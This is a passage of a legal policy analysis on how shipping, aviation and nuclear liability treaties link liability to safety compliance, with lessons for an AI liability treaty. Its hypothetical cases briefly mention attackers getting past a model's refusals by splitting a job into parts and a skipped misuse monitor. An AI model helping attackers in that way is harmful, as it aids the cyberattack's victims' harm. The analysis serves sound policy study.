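An owner that caused the damage by wilful misconduct lost the refund. Otherwise, under Article 5(3), the Fund could refuse all or part of it by proving that the ship had broken one of the listed conventions, that the breach resulted from the owner's actual fault or privity, and that the breach had at least partly caused the accident or the damage. The listed conventions covered pollution, safety of life at sea, load lines and the prevention of collisions. Actual fault or privity also broke the 1969 cap, but there the owner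 had to disprove its own fault to keep the cap.

An owner did not lose the refund for a breach alone, which is the main difference from a rule that protects only certified companies. In the hospital case, a developer that had skipped a paperwork requirement would have kept its refund, because the missing paperwork did not let the attackers in.

The convention also gave shipowners a financial incentive to follow safety rules that their governments had not accepted. Only ships flying the flag of a Fund member could receive the refund, which gave owners a reason to want their flag states to join. Article 5(3) applied whether or not the flag state had joined the safety convention in question, so a ship could lose the refund for sailing overloaded even if its flag state had never accepted the load line rules. An AI treaty could copy this, so that a developer in a country that joined the liability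 convention but rejected the safety standard would still have a financial reason to follow the standard.

### The Rio Orinoco

In October 1990 the Rio Orinoco, an asphalt carrier registered in the Cayman Islands, anchored in the Gulf of St Lawrence to repair its engine. It dragged its anchors in bad weather and ran aground on Anticosti Island in Canada. About 185 tonnes of fuel oil came ashore, and the clean-up cost the IOPC Fund Can$12.8 million.

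The IOPC Fund (1995) summarised the Canadian investigators' findings. The main engine had failed several times because the fuel was heavily contaminated. Only one of the three generators was fully working when the ship left Curaçao. The master, chief officer and chief engineer lacked the certificates the Cayman Islands required. The ship's management company, some of whose senior people were part-owners of its vessels, knew about the problems with both the machinery and the crew.

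The classification society Det Norske Veritas, a private body that inspects ships, still listed the ship as meeting its requirements because nobody had told the society about the state of the engine room. The owner would probably have qualified for the refund if it had depended on holding a certificate, but it depended on the ship's actual condition, so the Fund could disregard the certificate.

Even so, finding a breach that counted was difficult. The Fund's experts saw no evidence that the ship had broken the pollution, load line or collision rules, or that its construction or equipment fell short of SOLAS. The officers' missing certificates breached a 1978 convention on training seafarers, but Article 5(3) did not list that convention, so the breach appeared not to count. That left a general rule in SOLAS that owners must maintain a ship after its survey so that it stays fit to go to sea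 without danger.

That was enough for the Fund's committee to decide in April 1995 that the owner's fault had led to the poor maintenance, and that the poor maintenance had "wholly caused" the accident and the pollution. The Fund therefore owed no refund, as the IOPC Fund's *1995 English Annual Report* (1995) and the IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (1995) record.

The refund was Can$295,654, little more than 2 per cent of what the Fund had paid out, but the Fund kept it. In 1993 the Fund had sued the owner, the managing company and the insurer to recover the whole Can$12.8 million, claiming that the owner had lost its right to the liability cap. It dropped the claims against the owner and the manager because they were unlikely to have any assets. It dropped the claim against the insurer, after taking Swedish legal advice, because of a pay-to-be-paid clause. Refusing the refund required only a vote,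 since the money was still in the Fund's account. Withholding a benefit therefore works even against a company that could not pay damages.

However, the loss from the refusal fell on the insurer, which had guaranteed the capped sum and went without the refund, rather than on the company that had neglected the ship. Such refusals could still improve safety indirectly if insurers responded by inspecting engine rooms or charging more for badly run ships. But insurers would do this only if they expected refusals, which seem to have been rare.

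### Other decisions on the refund

In most of the other decisions, the owner kept its refund. According to the IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (1996), the committee did not oppose a refund in October 1996 because investigators had found neither fault by the owner nor a breach of a listed convention. According to the IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (1997), the committee saw no grounds a year later to refuse a refund after a master had sailed through a prohibited area, because the fault was the master's. The owner of the Sea Empress kept both its refund and its cap.

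The harder cases tended to end in negotiation. The committee postponed its decision on the Braer's refund, worth 1,447,500 SDR, and invited the Fund's director to suggest that the owner and insurer should not press for it. Two months later it postponed a refund decision again, apparently on the same ship, because the director was still talking to the insurer (IOPC Funds, *Decision ID*, 1996). For the Haven, which spilled oil off Italy in 1991, the owner, its insurer and the Fund settled the refund in a separate agreement alongside a global settlement in 1999 (IOPC Funds, 2020). After another spill, the owner and insurer promised the refund to the people claiming compensation, and the Fund thanked them (IOPC Funds, *Decisión nº*, 2001).

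Insurers disliked having the owner's fault examined. During the Braer discussions, their representatives told the committee that the oil conventions worked because compensation did not generally depend on fault, so few cases ended up in court. They said disputes over caps and recovery would take resources away from paying claims quickly. The insurers had an interest in saying so, but their argument has some merit. The Fund needed technical experts, two Scottish advocates, a Norwegian professor and law firms in two countries to work out its position on one ship, with a refund of less than £1.4 million at stake.

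The refund also probably never persuaded an owner to repair a boiler. If a 50,000-ton tanker had a one in a thousand chance each year of a spill big enough to reach its cap, the refund was worth 1,650 SDR a year to its owner and insurer together. An AI version would have the same weakness. Suppose a fund reimbursed a quarter of the $1.5 billion cap, or $375 million, to developers that met the standard. If the chance of an accident were 1 per cent, the refund would be worth $3.75 million to a developer, while meeting the standard might cost $50 million. A refund could reward compliance without taking anything from victims, but it would have to be many times larger to change what developers do.

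### Why the refund disappeared in 1992

The 1992 Protocol, reproduced in the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's *International Maritime Organization Protocol of 1992 to amend the International Convention* (1992), deleted Article 5 of the Fund Convention and dropped relief for shipowners as one of the Fund's aims. Its text contains no explanation for either change.

Governments had evidently agreed to drop the refund in the mid-1980s, so the refusal in the Rio Orinoco case and the quarrel over the Braer cannot explain the decision. Both came after 1992, and according to the Fund's annual report, the 1992 Protocols repeated the substance of two 1984 Protocols that had never received enough ratifications.

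Governments probably dropped the refund because it was mainly a way to divide the bill between shipowners and oil companies, and they had found a simpler one. The 1971 convention justified the refund by the extra burden that strict liability had put on owners. By 1992 strict liability was more than twenty years old, and the new Protocols raised the cap for a 50,000-ton ship from 6.65 million to 21.9 million SDR. It would have been odd to triple the owner's share and then have oil companies refund part of it. The preamble to the 1992 Protocol still refers to sharing costs between shipping and oil interests, but the Protocol no longer includes the refund or its safety conditions.

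If that is right, the repeal is weak evidence on whether linking liability to safety conventions is a good idea, because governments were not voting on that. It does show that no government valued the link enough to save it, since they could have kept a refund conditional on safety while raising the other figures. Since 1992, an owner's compliance with SOLAS has had no direct effect on the size of its cap, and a breach matters only as evidence of recklessness.

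### An AI company that holds its own test results

If an AI convention capped certified developers' liability at $1.5 billion and borrowed the 1992 wording for breaking the cap, victims would have better evidence than they do in shipping. A tanker's crew may know about defects at sea and never report them, whereas a developer has dated test results on its own servers, with the names of the people who read them.

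The network would first have to show that the act was the company's own. In the hospital case, a manager refused by email to pay $300,000 for a monitor that would have caught the attackers. On the reasoning in the Polsteam case, that refusal would not be the developer's personal act, and so would not break the cap, unless the manager helped to direct the company. The network would have a real argument if the chief executive had seen the email and results showing that attackers could avoid the model's refusals nine times out of ten by splitting up a job.

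The word "probably" would cause more trouble. In the earlier example, a developer that takes no precautions runs a 2 per cent chance of a $10 billion accident. Even if its board recorded that figure and released the model anyway, the developer could keep the cap, because the board knew that the accident would probably not happen. Few pre-release estimates of a model's catastrophic risk would reach 50 per cent, if only because few developers would release a model they believed would probably cause a catastrophe. The clause would therefore let developers keep the cap in the cases that worry people most.

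The test for losing the cap might be easier to meet when failures are small and frequent. If tests show that a payment model sends one transfer in a million to the wrong account, and banks use it for 100 million transfers a month, the developer knows that about 100 a month will be misdirected. Damage is then almost certain, although any single transfer is very likely to be safe. The developer would reply that it expected small errors, not a $6 billion loss, and the court would have to decide whether both count as "such damage". Shipping cases offer limited help because a tanker makes far fewer voyages than a payment model makes transfers.

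The wording would also treat a developer that looked for a danger worse than one that avoided looking. If two companies release models with the same flaw, the one that tested for it and released the model anyway may lose its cap, while the one that never ran the test keeps its cap because it cannot have known. Under the old rule of actual fault, the second company would also risk losing its cap, since a prudent company would have tested. Ball's plan, which withdraws protection for gross negligence, would also give victims an argument against the second company.

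A treaty could keep the modern legal test and remove this advantage by copying the ISM Code's reporting line. The standard could list the tests a developer must run and require a named director to receive the results. A developer that skipped a listed test, or kept the results from the director, would lose the cap for any damage the test would have predicted, whether or not anyone in senior management knew. Victims would have to prove what the missing test would have shown. They could try to do this by running it on the model, provided the developer had kept a copy of the version that caused the harm.

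## Two tiers of liability in aviation, and a presumption for secure airlines

Airlines gave up their liability cap for passenger death and injury under a 1999 treaty, whereas shipowners kept theirs and made it harder to break. Under that treaty, an airline must prove that it took care if it wants to pay less than the full loss. A second treaty, agreed in 2009, covers people on the ground harmed by hijacked aircraft and gives airlines with a working security system a legal presumption in their favour. The 1999 treaty has about 140 parties, while the 2009 treaty has ten and has never come into force.

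### How the Montreal Convention splits a claim

The 1999 Montreal Convention covers international flights. Its text appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (2004). Under Article 17, an airline is liable if a passenger is killed or physically injured in an accident on board or while boarding or leaving the plane. The claimant does not have to show that the airline was careless.

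Article 21 then divides the claim at a threshold. For the part below the threshold, the airline cannot exclude or limit its liability, although it owes less if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury. The airline also owes the part above the threshold, unless it proves either that the damage was not due to negligence or other wrongdoing by the airline, its staff or its agents, or that the damage was due solely to the wrongdoing of a third party.

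The threshold started at 100,000 SDR. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, reviews it every five years for inflation. According to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024), it rose from 128,821 SDR to 151,880 SDR on 28 December 2024. ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) gives the dollar value of the new threshold at the time as about $202,500.

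Suppose sudden turbulence throws a passenger against the cabin ceiling, and the injury costs 500,000 SDR. The airline owes 151,880 SDR however well the crew behaved. It avoids paying the other 348,120 if it proves that the pilots had no warning and that the crew did everything properly. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it pays the full 500,000, because it carries the burden of proof. If the passenger had ignored the seat-belt sign and the court attributes a fifth of the injury to that, an airline that cannot prove it took proper care pays 400,000.

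ICAO's documents call the threshold a "limit", but it caps an airline's liability only if the airline proves one of the two defences.

### The cap that airlines gave up

The Warsaw Convention of 1929, which the Montreal Convention replaced, did cap liability, at 125,000 gold francs per passenger, for decades roughly $8,300. A family could get more only by proving wilful misconduct. Later agreements raised the cap, to $75,000 for flights serving the United States, but still required proof of very bad conduct to exceed it. Families faced the same problem as the IOPC Fund did with the Braer, because the company held the evidence of what it knew.

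According to its preamble, governments adopted the Montreal Convention to modernise the Warsaw rules, return to a single set of rules, protect consumers and provide "equitable compensation based on the principle of restitution".

The airlines' earlier practice helps explain their reasons. In the mid-1990s many of them agreed among themselves to waive the cap. European Union law then removed it for the Union's own airlines and barred them from contesting the first 100,000 SDR of a claim, the figure the convention adopted. For these carriers the convention changed little. It gave them one rule across many countries and a defence against large claims when they were not at fault, and they could insure the rest. Clyde & Co's *Montreal Convention Liability Limits* (2024) counted 140 parties to the convention in December 2024.

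The convention still caps airlines' liability for lost baggage and delay at low amounts. Passengers can break these caps only by proving intent or the kind of recklessness that breaks the cap under the modern oil treaty.

The Warsaw cap was introduced when the airline industry was new and stayed in place for decades after the industry had matured. A temporary cap for AI developers, meant to last until insurers learn to price the risk, would probably also be hard to remove.

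### Flight PS752 and the ICAO manual

Neither tier refers to ICAO's safety standards. Below the threshold an airline's care is irrelevant. Above it, compliance counts only as evidence.

A Canadian case shows how this works. On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces were expecting retaliation. The airline accepted that it owed the first tier, about C$235,000 per passenger. To avoid unlimited liability beyond that, it had to prove that it was not negligent in letting the flight leave. It failed to prove this at trial and lost its appeal in *N.S. v. Ukraine International Airlines PJSC* (Court of Appeal for Ontario, 2025).

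The trial judge looked at ICAO documents, an industry audit standard, Ukrainian law and the airline's own manuals. The most relevant was an ICAO manual on assessing the risk of flying over or near conflict zones. Although the manual is only advisory, the judge held that the airline had to follow ICAO's guidance to meet the standard of care. Obeying Ukrainian law or its own manuals would not have been enough.

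The airline's director of aviation security had assessed the flight alone that morning, apparently because it was the day after Ukrainian Orthodox Christmas and he did not want to disturb his colleagues. He missed an American notice, issued at 3:37 a.m., that barred US aircraft from Iranian airspace, and a warning from the risk consultancy Osprey, issued at about 4:15, that rated the danger extreme. He did not tell the pilot or the airline's operations centre about the missile attack. The flight took off at 6:12.

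Eight other flights had left the same airport since the attack began, six of them after the American notice. The director inferred that the other airlines had judged the risk acceptable, but he had not asked any of them. The courts refused to treat these departures as proof that flying was safe. An AI developer that defended a release by pointing to similar models its rivals had released would face the same objection.

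The airline could not blame Iran alone either, although Iran's forces fired the missiles. The defence requires a third party to be *solely* at fault, and the airline had itself been negligent. In the hospital case, the attackers would be the third party, and the developer probably could not blame them alone because the monitor was missing.

The airline also had to prove that its negligence had not caused the harm. This rule would help the hospital network more than any other in the convention. The developer, which holds the logs, would have to prove that a monitor would have missed the attackers, so the network would not have to prove that a monitor would have caught them.

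The Court of Appeal for Ontario noted that no earlier case had dealt with the question, and it declined to endorse the claimants' experts' reading of the ICAO manual as conclusively correct. Its ruling did not cover claims from the same crash that fell under the Warsaw Convention, so families' rights depended on which treaty governed their relative's journey. The trial judge ordered the airline to pay almost C$5 million in legal costs and disbursements for a trial about liability alone, with damages still to be decided.

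### The 2009 convention on hijacked aircraft

The Montreal Convention protects passengers, but people on the ground had only an older treaty, signed in Rome in 1952. According to LegaCarta's *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties*, it made operators of foreign aircraft liable regardless of fault, but within limits. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in. Work on a replacement treaty began soon afterwards. According to Mondaq's *Conventions on third party damage move a step closer*, 81 states attended the 2009 Montreal conference that completed it.

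The text, in the Centre for International Law's *2009 Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009), covers damage on the ground from "unlawful interference", which means hijacking, sabotage and similar crimes. It has three layers:

1. The airline pays without proof of fault, up to a cap that depends on the aircraft's weight. The cap runs from 750,000 SDR for the smallest aircraft to 700 million SDR for those above 500 tonnes, and the airline must insure its liability.
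2. An international fund pays up to another 3 billion SDR. Passengers and cargo shippers finance it through a charge on each departure.
3. The airline pays any remaining loss, but only if a victim proves that the airline or its employees contributed to the event intentionally, or recklessly and with knowledge that damage would probably result.

Suppose hijackers crash a 250-tonne airliner into a city, causing 1 billion SDR of damage from death and injury and 5 billion SDR of property damage. The airline's liability is capped at 500 million SDR, and the fund adds 3 billion. Death and injury claims come first, so those victims receive their 1 billion in full. Property owners share the remaining 2.5 billion, half of what they lost, and can claim the other half only in the third layer.

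### The presumption in Article 23(4)

Compliance with a safety standard matters in the third layer. Under Article 23(4), the court must presume that an airline or its senior management was not reckless if the airline proves that it "established and implemented" a system to comply with the security requirements that ICAO sets for airlines and airports. Those requirements are in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO.

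The airline does not need a certificate, but it must show that it put its security system into practice, and written procedures alone do not show this. It does not have to show that the system worked on the day. Under a rule like this, Ukraine International Airlines could have begun to prove it had a system by pointing to its security department, which had three qualified staff. In the PS752 case, the courts instead looked at what one of them did in a few hours.

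The test refers to Annex 17 as applied by the law of the airline's home state. A court in Brazil judging a Canadian airline would therefore ask what Canadian law required. The airline doesn't have to satisfy the rules of every country it flies over, but a government with lax rules can make the presumption easy for its own airlines to obtain.

The presumption covers recklessness but not intent. A separate provision, Article 23(3), frees the airline from additional compensation for an employee's conduct if the airline proves that it had a proper system for selecting and monitoring staff.

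Article 23(4) does not specify how a victim can rebut the presumption, so the presumption could provide anything from negligible to nearly full protection in the third layer. No court has had to rule on the question.

Either way, the link does much less harm to victims than the American immunity bills would. An airline's security record has no effect on the first two layers, so the 3.5 billion SDR in the example is payable whether or not the airline followed Annex 17.

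### The manufacturer's defence

Article 29 prevents people on the ground from suing anyone except the airline, the fund and those who committed, organised or financed the attack. Victims therefore cannot sue the manufacturer. The airline and the fund can sue it to recover what they have paid, but Article 27 blocks this if the manufacturer proves that it met the mandatory design requirements for the aircraft, its engines or its components.

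This is a complete compliance defence. The drafters' reason was that governments decide whether an airliner must carry anti-missile equipment or a reinforced cockpit door, and a manufacturer that builds what they approve has little say. The argument is weaker where a regulator approves a design without understanding its dangers, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The defence covers only design, so a manufacturer that fitted a door lock badly could still face a claim, though normally only up to the amount it could have insured on commercially reasonable terms.

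As with the old refund to shipowners, victims do not pay for this reward, because the airline or the fund bears the loss if the manufacturer's defence succeeds.

### Why the treaty is not in force

Airlines wanted an unbreakable cap on their liability. During the drafting, their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), argued that terrorists attack states, not airlines, and that insurers were withdrawing cover for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. IATA's *Modernization of the Rome Convention of 1952* (2007) warned that a breakable cap would make the limits "illusory" and produce a convention that was "not ratifiable". The airlines had also sought a certified safe harbour in return for accepting strict liability. The convention instead gave them a cap that a victim could break by proving recklessness, and a presumption that helps secure airlines defend the cap.

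The prediction came true, though not necessarily for that reason. To enter into force, the treaty needs 35 states whose airports together had at least 750 million departing passengers in the previous year. ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* lists three ratifications and seven accessions, the latest from Ghana in June 2018. Excluding Gabon, those states declared about 13.4 million passengers in total, less than 2 per cent of the requirement. The Centre for International Law counted ten parties in October 2025. None is a major aviation market, and ICAO's *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026) lists the Montreal Convention, but not this treaty, among those that member states should join.

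Fading urgency and weak airline support are more likely reasons for the treaty's failure than the charge on passengers. Years passed without another attack like those of 2001, and the airlines had little reason to lobby for a treaty that left out their main demand. The charge was probably not the obstacle, because with 750 million passengers a year, about 1 SDR per departure would fill the fund within the treaty's target of four years, even if cargo paid nothing. With only the 13.4 million passengers of the present parties, the charge would be about 56 SDR, which explains the high threshold.

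The treaty's failure is weak evidence against linking liability to a security standard, because the airlines complained that the treaty protected them too little. It is better evidence that an industry may not support a treaty that gives it a presumption when it asked for an unbreakable cap. An AI treaty that relied on developers to lobby for ratification would face the same risk.

### Tickets, strangers and AI

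Airlines could accept the Montreal rules partly because they know how many people they carry. Each passenger buys a ticket whose price includes the cost of insurance, and the number of seats limits the number of claims. For the 167 passengers on PS752, first-tier liability at today's threshold would total about 25 million SDR, or $34 million.

An AI developer has no such limit, because its model can harm people who aren't its customers. If a model contributed to an attack that killed 100,000 people, a first tier of $202,500 each would come to more than $20 billion, roughly the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover for a single claim. The developer would owe that much even if it had been careful.

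The threshold also works badly when many people suffer small losses. Suppose the $6 billion in the payments case came from two million bank customers who lost $3,000 each. Every claim would fall below the threshold, so the developer would be strictly liable for the whole sum, whatever its safety record. Almost all of a hospital network's single $40 million claim would fall in the second tier, where liability would depend on the developer's care. A treaty could avoid this by setting the threshold per accident, but then a victim's right to payment regardless of fault would depend on how many other people the accident harmed.

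The 2009 layers fit strangers better. With the $1.5 billion cap from the payments example, the hospital network would recover its $40 million without proving anything about the monitor. In the payments case, a fund as large as the aviation one, about $4 billion, would bring the total to $5.5 billion, more than the victims could collect under unlimited liability from a developer with only $4 billion. A safety standard would matter only for the last $500 million of losses. But the aviation convention does not mention purely financial losses, so an AI version would have to add them before these victims received anything.

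Aviation negotiators also disagreed about how generous to be towards strangers. At the 2009 conference, IATA argued that people on the ground should have protection at least as good as passengers' but not better. The argument for giving them better protection is that passengers choose to fly and can buy extra insurance, while people on the ground have made no choice. The conference also adopted a separate convention for ordinary crashes, under which simple negligence is enough for an airline to lose its liability cap. The more lenient rule for airlines therefore applied only where a criminal had caused the damage. An AI treaty could similarly include a presumption in developers' favour when someone misuses a model, as in the hospital attack, but not when the model itself fails, as in the payments case.

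It would still need a substitute for aircraft weight, which roughly indicates how much damage a crash can do. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but Ball's objection to thresholds based on training computation applies here too.

The treaty would also have to decide who counts as the airline. The 2009 convention defines the operator as the person who makes use of the aircraft, and hijackers do not become the operator by seizing the controls. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it looks like an operator, even when criminals misuse its service. But the banks in the payments case also make use of the model, and if a court treated them as the operators, the developer would become the manufacturer. The customers could then claim only from the banks and the fund, and a developer that had met the mandatory design rules would owe nothing to anyone.

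## Why nuclear liability treaties ignore compliance with safety standards

The government of the country where a nuclear plant stands names the plant's operator, normally the company that holds the licence, and a court hearing a claim must accept that choice. The operator pays for radiation damage up to a fixed amount, whether or not it followed the safety rules. Shipping and aviation treaties let a company's conduct affect its liability in some circumstances, but the nuclear treaties almost never do.

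Three treaties contain the main rules on nuclear liability. A group of mostly European states agreed the Paris Convention in 1960 and amended it in 1964, 1982 and 2004, according to the consolidated text in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022). The Vienna Convention of 1963 has similar rules and is open to all countries. It falls under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also publishes the main international safety standards for reactors. The 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation, in force since 2015, adds an international fund and an annex of liability rules for countries outside the two older treaties, such as the United States. The British government presented it to Parliament in January 2026 as *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026).

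### What careful and careless operators owe

Suppose two European reactors each have an accident that causes €2 billion of damage. One operator had exceeded every IAEA safety standard, and the other had ignored warnings about a faulty pump for three years. If their governments had set liability at the Paris Convention's minimum, each operator would owe €700 million.

Taking care does not reduce an operator's liability under the nuclear treaties. Victims have to prove only that the accident caused their damage. The operator "cannot escape liability by proving diligence on its part", according to the commentary in the IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*. War and insurrection are defences, and a court may reduce a victim's award if the victim was grossly negligent or caused the damage on purpose. The Vienna and supplementary conventions also excuse operators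 for damage caused by exceptional natural disasters, unless national law provides otherwise.

Under the Paris Convention, a reactor operator is liable even for an accident caused by terrorism, according to the official commentary, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020). If an AI treaty treated the developer in the hospital case the same way, the developer would owe the $40 million despite its certificate and could not use the attack as a defence.

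A nuclear operator's carelessness does not increase the compensation its victims can receive. The annex to the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) lets a government limit the operator's liability for each accident, and no clause removes the limit for bad conduct. By contrast, the 1969 oil pollution convention, reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, removed the shipowner's limit in cases of actual fault. Nuclear victims also cannot avoid the limit by bringing an ordinary negligence claim, because they may sue only the operator, and only under the treaty's rules.

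Operators of less dangerous plants can have lower liability. For example, a state that is party to the Paris Convention may lower an operator's liability to €70 million for a small research reactor. The state must then cover damage above that amount, up to at least €700 million, so the lower liability does not reduce victims' compensation.

### When fault can cost an operator more than its limit

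The supplementary convention's one exception, Article IX(2), lets the operator's government pass a law to recover public money paid under the convention if the operator's fault caused the damage.

Suppose an accident causes 500 million SDR of damage and the operator's limit is 300 million. The operator pays 300 million and the international fund pays the other 200 million. If the operator was at fault, its government could reclaim the 200 million from the operator, which would then have paid for the whole accident. Victims would already have their money, as they did under the old refund to shipowners, and only the operator and the contributing governments would argue about fault.

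The convention does not define fault. To decide fault, a court would probably consider the plant's licence conditions and perhaps the IAEA's standards, as the Ontario courts consulted the ICAO manual in the PS752 case. But Article IX(2) is optional, and no accident has yet drawn on the fund, so the article's effect is untested.

Governments can also remove the limit on liability for all operators, whether or not they are careful. Few have done so, according to the IAEA's commentary, although in 2012 the agency's expert group noted a trend towards unlimited liability. Operators with unlimited liability still insure only a fixed amount.

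### Why the drafters left conduct out

The records do not directly explain why the treaties ignore compliance with safety standards. An IAEA committee held 17 sessions on reforming the liability system between 1990 and 1997. According to the agency, the debate before those sessions covered the size of the liability limit, the time allowed for claims, the defences, environmental damage and victims in non-member countries. That list does not include linking liability to safety compliance. The drafters may never have considered such a link, and any reasons they had must be inferred from the commentaries.

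The clearest reason the commentaries give is that ignoring compliance gets victims compensated faster. With strict liability and a single defendant, victims don't have to prove negligence in a complex technology or work out which of several companies was to blame. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* offers some evidence that victims do get paid. It reports that people evacuated from around the Fukushima plant in 2011 were awarded more than twice the total received by tsunami victims who stayed in the region. However, the association represents the industry, and the comparison is between legal compensation and disaster relief.

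The need to pay victims quickly explains why they do not have to prove fault before their first payment, but not why they can never use fault to get more. A treaty could pay them up to the limit at once and let them argue for more later, as the 2009 aviation convention would. Nuclear victims also still face some difficult questions, since someone who develops cancer 20 years after an accident has to prove that the accident caused it.

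Investors' need for certainty better explains why the liability limit is firm. According to the IAEA's commentary, suppliers in the 1950s were reluctant to sell fuel and equipment because they might face unlimited claims. Channelling solved this problem by sending every claim to the operator. The limit protected the operator, and the commentary says governments wanted to avoid discouraging nuclear activity. A limit that victims could break would have given investors less certainty.

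Some governments have since removed the limit, and their operators still run reactors, which suggests that a mature industry could operate under a limit that can be broken. But the protection has outlasted its original purpose. *Nuclear Liability* (Vasquez Maignan, 2024), a set of slides by a nuclear lawyer, justifies the special regime first as a way to develop a new source of energy, and now as a way to let a mature one supply low-carbon power.

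A third reason is that governments already controlled safety through licensing. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary describes the liability treaty as a supplement to measures on public health and accident prevention. If a regulator can close a badly run plant, there is less need for the treaty to punish its operator after an accident. This explanation fits the texts well, but it isn't explicit in the commentary, and it depends on a competent regulator.

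IAEA standards do not generally bind governments, but a treaty can make an outside standard binding by incorporating it by reference. The supplementary convention does this with criteria set by the IAEA's board, which a low-risk plant must meet before a government may exempt it from the convention. The drafters could have used the same method for safety rules, so the standards' non-binding status is the weakest explanation for leaving them out.

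### A safety condition for countries

The supplementary convention contains a safety condition, but it applies to countries, not operators. Under Article XVIII(1), a country with a nuclear plant can ratify only if it belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Article XIX(1) applies the same rule to countries that join later.

The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Supplemental Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, an article-by-article analysis, applies the condition to every country with a plant, although the slightly ambiguous wording could be read as covering only countries outside the Paris and Vienna conventions. Article XXII(3) supports the broader reading, because any member with a plant that leaves the safety convention also loses its place in the compensation scheme.

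The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) obliges its members to license nuclear plants and forbid unlicensed ones. The condition therefore means that countries need a licensing system to join the fund. With wide membership, the fund could add about 300 million SDR to the 300 million that each country must guarantee. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the plant's country.

The condition is easy to check, but it requires only that a country remain a party to the safety convention. A country with a weak regulator can therefore stay in the fund.

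The penalty also falls on the wrong people, the victims. If a country left the safety convention and then had an accident, its operator would owe the same as before, but victims would lose compensation from the international fund. Even victims in neighbouring countries that had stayed in both treaties would lose it, because the fund covers only accidents for which an operator in a member country is liable.

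An AI fund with the same rule would treat the payment victims in Brazil and Indonesia just as harshly. If Canada had left the safety treaty, these victims would lose access to the fund because of a decision by a government they did not elect. Under a better rule, the fund would still pay foreign victims and then bill Canada.

### Insurance, licences and the Price-Anderson Act

Insurance connects liability to safety at individual plants. Operators must hold cover, and an insurer must give the authorities at least two months' notice before cancelling it, so a regulator learns when an insurer has lost confidence in a plant. In the United States, insurers' engineers also inspect plants, as Trout notes in proposing a similar system for AI.

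Victims of a nuclear accident do not bear the risk of a badly written insurance policy. In its commentary, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency tells governments to reject policies with clauses that could make them ineffective, such as a clause that cancels cover for unpaid premiums. Presumably, governments should also reject policies that cancel cover when the operator breaks a safety rule. In the Braer case, by contrast, the ship's extra insurance was useless to victims once the owner had no money.

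The American system also requires reactor operators to hold liability cover as a condition of their licence. Tran explains that private companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because an accident might cost more than they owned, and neither insurers nor the government would accept unlimited losses. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which provided a federal guarantee. Congress later replaced most of that guarantee with a charge that all reactor operators would pay after a large accident.

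The act imposes strict liability only for accidents that cause substantial damage outside the plant, a narrower rule than Tran describes. The supplementary convention accepts this limit in a special clause for American law. Smaller accidents can still lead to disputes over whether the defendant took enough care.

Compliance has mattered in those cases. The American regulator decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was too small to trigger the strict rule. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that federal limits on radiation releases defined the operator's duty of care, so claimants had to prove that the plant had exceeded them. Operators facing ordinary American nuclear claims therefore have a strong compliance defence that the international treaties do not provide.

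### Does the limit make operators careless?

The lawyer Currie (2005) argues that although unlimited liability may ruin the operator, "limited liability may lead to the ruin of the victim". Currie also questions why countries without reactors should bear risks that are too large for insurers.

The limit can also weaken the operator's reason to take care. Suppose a plant worth €5 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that destroys it and causes €100 billion of damage to other people. A precaution costing €1 million a year would halve that chance, saving society an average of €5.25 million a year. But the operator can lose only its plant and the €700 million limit, so the precaution would save it an average of just €285,000 a year, and it would not pay for the precaution voluntarily.

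A conduct test could change that decision. Suppose the operator would lose its liability limit if it skipped the precaution, and it owned another €10 billion. Its expected loss without the precaution would be €1.57 million a year, compared with a total of about €1.29 million if it paid for the precaution, so it would pay. If the operator owned nothing except the plant, it would still refuse.

Defenders of the treaties reply that regulators and insurers make up for the missing incentive. Regulators can do so, because they can order the precaution regardless of the operator's assets. Insurers are less convincing substitutes, because the operator's limit also caps what they pay. In this example, an insurer covering €700 million would save only €35,000 a year from the precaution, so it would have little reason to require the operator to take it.

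Other pressures help a little. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, not only on minimum compliance. But the Fukushima disaster happened even though Japan's regulator had licensed the plant and Japanese law placed no limit on the operator's liability.

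### Which reasons apply to AI

The argument for quick payment also applies to AI, since people harmed by a complex model would find fault at least as hard to prove as victims of a reactor accident. Causation may be even harder to prove, because a hospital network hit by a cyberattack might never learn which model its attackers used, while the source of a reactor accident is obvious.

The argument about investment is much weaker for AI. Private companies would not build reactors without a limit on liability, but AI developers are already spending enormous sums without one. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold of $10 billion would make little sense if liability were deterring investors.

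The licensing argument does not yet apply to AI, because no government supervises frontier developers as closely as nuclear regulators supervise reactors, with inspectors on site and the power to shut a plant down. AI developers also lack one of the strongest incentives in the nuclear example, where most of what the operator stood to lose was its own plant. A developer whose model sends $6 billion to the wrong accounts may lose customers, but the model still works.

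If an AI treaty copied the nuclear treaties' limit on liability before governments had built a system for licensing AI developers, it would remove much of the pressure that liability puts on developers without replacing it with anything comparable. Governments could license developers first, or they could let a developer's conduct affect how much it owes.

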